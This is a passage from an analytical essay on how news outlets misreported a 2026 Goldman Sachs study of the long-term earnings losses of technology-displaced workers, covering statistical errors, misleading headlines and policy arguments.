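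Only Sor and Lichtenberg reported the 5-point gap between workers displaced by technology and other displaced workers. CNN and Futurism compared technology-displaced workers only with people who had never been displaced. Their readers could easily blame technology for that whole difference, although about half of it is associated with losing a job of any kind.

Sor's description of the other displaced workers as having lost their jobs "for other reasons" is a smaller problem. Mei and Rindels sorted people by occupation, not by the reason for the job loss.

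### "Tech workers" and the 40% rise

Sozzi presented the study as a blunt message to "tech workers being displaced by AI". HR Grapevine repeated most of his sentence almost word for word on 7 April, and IBTimes UK wrote "technology workers". Mei's own phrase was "workers displaced from technology-disrupted occupations", which Sozzi quoted in his next paragraph.

Because of this mistake, claims clerks and other routine office workers could see a headline about tech workers and skip the article, even though they have more reason to worry about the study's results than most programmers do.

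Sozzi also wrote that technology companies had announced 18,720 job cuts in March, 40% more than a year earlier. The increase for March was 24%, and 40% was the increase for the first quarter. In his next sentence, he called the figure the highest "year-to-date total" since 2023, which only makes sense for the quarter, so he probably dropped the quarterly total while condensing the release from Challenger, Gray & Christmas. IBTimes UK and Tech Newsday repeated the mistake, which they could have caught by checking the figure for March 2025. If 18,720 were a 40% increase, companies would have announced about 13,400 technology cuts that month, but the published figure was 15,055.

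All three outlets also reported that more than 52,000 American technology workers had been laid off in the first quarter. However, the firm's total of 52,050 was a count of announced job cuts, and about a fifth of them may have been jobs at Dell that had ended before February.

Press reports that paired the study with these cuts made it look like a forecast for the people who had just lost their jobs. Sozzi, for example, listed Amazon among the companies whose layoffs already showed AI's impact, although Amazon's chief executive had denied that AI caused the October round. The managers Amazon laid off may have skills that other employers still want.

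IBTimes UK added errors of its own. Sozzi had written that the next job would "probably" pay less, but IBTimes UK called pay cuts "almost inevitable". The average loss was a little over 3%, and many people can do better than that.

IBTimes UK also said that even a 3% loss could add up over time. Mei and Rindels had followed people for ten years and found that the earnings of workers displaced by technology grew 5 percentage points less than those of other displaced workers. IBTimes UK's guess was reasonable, but it had to guess because it relied on Sozzi, who had left out this finding, the most important in the study.

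### Two ways to misreport a 10-point gap

Wallace and Wilkins reported a ten-year figure, but each changed its meaning. In the earlier $60,000 example with 20% growth, the worker displaced by technology ends up earning $66,000, which is $6,000 less than a worker who was never displaced.

Wallace wrote that earnings were 10 percentage points "below" those of other workers. If readers took this to mean 10% lower, they would calculate the displaced worker's earnings as $64,800. Wilkins described earnings growth as "nearly 10 percent slower", which would give about $70,800.

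Wilkins had one of the most alarming headlines of the month and, taken literally, the smallest loss of pay, at $1,200 a year.

Peng estimated that AI had eliminated 25,000 jobs a month and added 9,000, for a net loss of 16,000. Curry made a similar mistake by writing that 9,000 jobs a month "were augmented", which suggests that people in existing jobs had begun to use AI, though far more than 9,000 people a month must have done that.

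### From "could" to harm already done

Mei and Rindels wrote that AI-driven displacement "could" impose lasting costs, as earlier waves of technology had. Sor and Wallace kept "could" in their opening lines, but their headlines were more definite. Fast Company's *If you lose your job to AI* (2026) predicted that the workers hit hardest by AI "will" take longer to find a job and "could" face financial consequences for up to a decade.

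Tech Newsday left out the uncertainty and wrote that people who were losing jobs to AI were struggling to find new ones and earning less when they did. Nobody had measured this by April 2026. Mei's October follow-up gave some support to the claim about longer searches, at least for people from AI-exposed jobs, but it was still too early to judge their pay.

The OECD's incident monitor went further than any of the newspapers. It classified the study as an AI incident, in which an AI system has caused harm, rather than a hazard, in which it might. It cited evidence of "realized harm rather than potential harm" and described AI's role as "clear and central". But the study's ten-year results come entirely from people who lost their jobs before generative AI was in use, so they support a "hazard" classification at most.

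The software that wrote the OECD entry seems to have worked from Wallace's article. The entry lists the same harms in the same order as her opening sentence: depressed income, delayed homeownership and a lower chance of marriage. In both texts, a sentence about recessions comes next. The entry also describes AI's effects as "impacting millions of workers". The only number in the millions in Wallace's article is the forecast of 11 million for the coming decade. If that was the source, the software presented a forecast as a description of the present.

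People use such databases to count how often AI does harm. The OECD states in a notice that the entry is not an official view, but someone counting incidents by type would have no reason to exclude it.

The same thing happened on a smaller scale when Goldman Sachs raised its forecast in June. PYMNTS wrote in its headline that AI "will eliminate" 15 million US jobs, but in its summary it wrote that AI "could" displace jobs. Briggs had been talking about people who would leave their jobs and find others.

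### Was Gen Z "taking the brunt" or not "the most at risk"?

Lichtenberg's two Fortune stories of 6 April came out less than three hours apart, with headlines that seem to contradict each other. In the earlier story, Gen Z (the generation born from about 1997) was "taking the brunt" of AI's effect on jobs, while in the later one it was not "the most at risk".

Both can be true, because Peng studied who was out of work and Mei and Rindels studied how people recovered after losing a job. Suppose an occupation would normally employ 100 young people and 100 older ones. AI leaves ten of the young people without a job, in some cases because an employer never fills a vacancy, and four of the older ones. Over the next ten years, each of the ten young people loses $20,000 in pay and each of the four older people loses $40,000. The young lose more as a group, $200,000 compared with $160,000, even though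 each older worker who loses a job loses twice as much.

The CHRO Association, which represents heads of human resources, made much the same distinction in its summary of the study. It wrote that most of the anxiety about AI was about "who loses work next", while Goldman's research was about what happens to people after they lose their jobs.

Lichtenberg's explanations are also more compatible than they first appear. In the story about Peng's estimate, he wrote that young workers had little protection because they lacked experience. In the story about displaced workers, he wrote that young workers had an advantage because they changed occupation easily. Experience may both protect workers from layoffs and make it harder for them to change occupation. Ten years of handling difficult insurance claims can make a clerk the last person her employer would let go, but if the whole department closes,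 much of what she knows may be useless elsewhere.

The later headline still claimed too much, because the study included nobody from Gen Z. By Lichtenberg's account, Mei and Rindels followed people born in the 1950s, 1960s and 1980s, so their "younger workers" were baby boomers and millennials at an earlier age. The two economists specified that younger workers had adjusted more flexibly "in the past". Lichtenberg concluded that older workers with occupation-specific skills should be the most worried. That depends on both how likely they are to lose their jobs and how much they lose if they do, and the study covers only how much they lose.

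Lichtenberg reported in the same article that people in the study who lost a job between 25 and 35 went on to build up less wealth than others. This is consistent with his headline, because young workers can recover better than older workers displaced by technology without recovering fully.

Lichtenberg called the result about young workers a "surprising twist", but the bank had made the same argument three months earlier. On 9 January, Semafor's *Youth projected to fare better than old over AI disruptions* (2026) reported that Goldman Sachs had told clients in a note that workers under 30 could change careers more easily and that older workers might lose the most earnings. The April study added evidence from four decades of work histories.

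Journalists kept reporting signs of harm to young workers over the summer. On 1 June Fortune (2026) described a "generational tilt, still forming", based on a slight positive correlation across industries between AI use and unemployment among workers under 30. In August a PYMNTS headline called entry-level workers "more vulnerable to AI displacement", though the research was largely about hiring. Graduates who are never hired are not displaced in Mei and Rindels's sense, so the headline did not distinguish displacement from a lack of hiring.

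In October Lichtenberg finally reported both findings in one article. He wrote that young people who lost AI-exposed jobs were getting back to work faster than older ones, but that other research suggested young people were being hit "at the front door", when they tried to get hired in the first place.

He also reported Goldman Sachs's finding that college students were increasingly choosing subjects that lead to jobs with less AI exposure and stronger growth. This shift is encouraging for the students, but it will make the figures on young workers harder to interpret. If fewer people train as programmers, the number of young programmers will fall even if employers are as willing to hire them as before.

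### Very little coverage in Europe

IBTimes UK seems to have been the only established European news outlet to report the study in April, though short items are easy to miss. The French, German, Italian and Spanish press appear not to have covered it. IBTimes UK relied on Yahoo Finance and used only American figures. It did not address whether British workers who lost jobs to technology would fare as badly.

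*Goldman Sachs Warns of 'Scarring Effect'*, a blog post by the small Irish company FoxxeLabs, ends with a list of open questions, including how Ireland's labour market would affect the outcome. The post opens by wrongly describing the research as being about workers "across Europe". It names Goldman Sachs Research as its source, but its description of the results closely follows Wallace's wording.

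Another question on the list is whether retraining and similar help can reduce the damage. Mei and Rindels partly answered it when they found that people who retrained did somewhat better, a finding Wallace had reported.

FoxxeLabs argued that the study was especially relevant to Ireland because Irish jobs were more exposed to AI than jobs in any other country. Exposure affects how many people might lose their jobs, but how well they would recover depends on other things, including benefits, training and how many employers are hiring. The headlines about Gen Z contain the same confusion between exposure and recovery.

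The blog reported the March figures more carefully than Yahoo Finance had, correctly giving 40% as the quarterly rise in technology cuts. It also included a warning from Deutsche Bank analysts that "AI redundancy washing", or blaming AI for layoffs with other causes, would be a significant feature of 2026.

Economists have good reason to doubt that the American results apply in Europe, since displaced workers' losses varied widely even among the seven European countries that Bertheau and colleagues compared. The comparison did not include Britain or Ireland, so journalists could not have used it to check whether the results apply there. It also covered displaced workers in general, so it does not show whether those from technology-disrupted occupations do worse than others in Europe. The Swedish study of declining occupations offers some guidance on that question, and it found small losses.

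Other European outlets covered parts of the story without mentioning the study. On 2 April the Italian news agency Radiocor reported the 60,620 job cuts in an English-language item, *US planned job cuts rise in March* (2026). It compared the total with the figures for the previous month and for March 2025, and included Andy Challenger's remark about the federal layoffs. Unlike most American reports, it did not mention AI, which employers blamed for a quarter of the cuts.

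On 8 April, TechRepublic's German edition published, in English, Curry's article about the 16,000 jobs a month, which reported that women and entry-level workers faced the sharpest early effects. In Denmark, Stefansen's *Goldman Sachs* (2026) reprinted one of the bank's newsletters in the business weekly Økonomisk Ugebrev on 27 March, ten days before the study came out. In the newsletter, the bank said that about 300 million jobs worldwide were exposed to automation by AI. The rest of the item on jobs was about the American labour market and included nothing on what happens to displaced workers later in life.

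### Is "scarring" a matter of policy?

Wilkins criticized the study more directly than anyone else in the April coverage. He thought severance pay and job placement could reduce the "scarring", and he also suggested taxes on automation and more democratic control of decisions at work.

Wilkins is right that the losses aren't fixed, as the differences between European countries suggest, but Mei and Rindels did not present them as fixed. According to Sor, they wrote that retraining programmes "could help to mitigate" the effects. Wilkins left this out, although it was the study's only evidence on a remedy. "Scarring" is also a standard term in economics, and does not indicate whether the harm could have been prevented.

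The measures on his list would also have different effects. Three months' severance pay would give the worker on $60,000 a total of $15,000, a little under half of the $33,000 she loses over ten years in the earlier example. It would help her through a long search, and perhaps let her turn down a bad job, but it would not restore the value of her old skills. A tax on automation might reduce the number of people who lose their jobs, but it would also slow productivity growth, and it would help those who still lost their jobs only if the government spent the money on them. Job placement comes closest to addressing the problem Mei and Rindels described, provided it leads people to better jobs and not just the first one available.

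The Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, makes a broader argument, not written in reply to the study, that technology is unlikely to directly threaten American workers' pay and employment and that the real problem is employers' power over them. It attributes slow wage growth since 1979 to governments that let unions weaken, seldom raised the minimum wage and tolerated high unemployment. It says that blaming technology excuses the people who made those choices.

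The Institute's best evidence that technology is not the main cause of workers' troubles comes from the late 1990s, which most Americans remember as good years for workers. The internet was spreading and productivity was growing quickly, yet unemployment was low enough that employers had to compete for staff, and wages rose.

This is a strong argument about workers as a whole, but it doesn't contradict Mei and Rindels, who studied the minority displaced by technology. A travel agent could lose her job to online booking in 1999 and earn less for a decade while average wages rose. The Institute accepts that technology can reduce demand for particular jobs, but argues that growth elsewhere can make up for the losses as long as people and businesses keep spending. That is probably right for total employment, but the study is about what happens to displaced workers when they take those other jobs.

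Employers' power might still explain part of her loss. The Institute points out that changing jobs is hard because it can mean a new commute, new childcare and a different health insurer, so employers can pay less than they would if workers moved freely. Unemployed people have even less bargaining power. But people displaced from stable occupations also had to bargain while unemployed, and they lost almost nothing when they found new work. Something else must explain the extra loss among workers displaced by technology. The most likely explanation is that fewer employers wanted their skills, in which case technology weakened their bargaining position.

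The Institute and the Goldman economists agree that a strong economy is important. Mei and Rindels found that losing a job to technology hurt workers more in a recession, and the Institute wants governments to keep unemployment low. Low unemployment could well help displaced workers more than retraining, which Mei and Rindels found had modest benefits.

The Institute is less convincing when it calls measures aimed at particular technologies mostly a distraction. Its example is hiring software in the mid-2010s, which many employers set to reject anyone who had been out of work for more than six months. It argues that banning this would only have given some unemployed people jobs at the expense of others, because there were too few jobs. It is right that a ban would not have increased the number of people in work. But if the software keeps rejecting the same people, they may be unemployed for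 years while others find work in weeks. Sharing the available jobs more evenly could then reduce lasting harm, even if it created no new jobs.

### Goldman's own cautions

Goldman Sachs was usually more cautious than the headlines. Mei and Rindels did not estimate how many people AI would displace, and Peng warned that her estimate probably overstated AI's effect. Lichtenberg reported her warning, but the article's headline stated that AI "is cutting" 16,000 jobs a month. In its own summary, published on 24 April, Goldman Sachs called the effect "a modest net drag".

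The bank became less reserved over the year. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* that in August the bank described the effects as clearly visible in the data but "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers". In a memo that circulated in late October, Goldman reported that the effects had spread beyond technology to finance, telecommunications and administrative services.

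By then Wilkins had become more cautious than the bank. In his December article he warned that anyone who blamed the layoffs strictly on automation "might be jumping the gun", because there was little evidence that AI was making workplaces more productive. He cited a report by ActivTrak, a company that analyses how people work, in which employees who used AI worked 90 minutes a day longer than those who did not.

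The ActivTrak figure only weakly supports Wilkins's point. Longer hours don't show that people got less done per hour, and the busiest employees may have been the most likely to try AI. The academic studies that Goldman Sachs reviewed found that AI made people 23% faster on average at the tasks tested. Even before productivity rises, a company can cut jobs because its managers expect AI to do the work or because they want to pay for computing power. In either case, the workers would have lost their jobs because of AI even though, as Wilkins says, automation had not yet replaced them.
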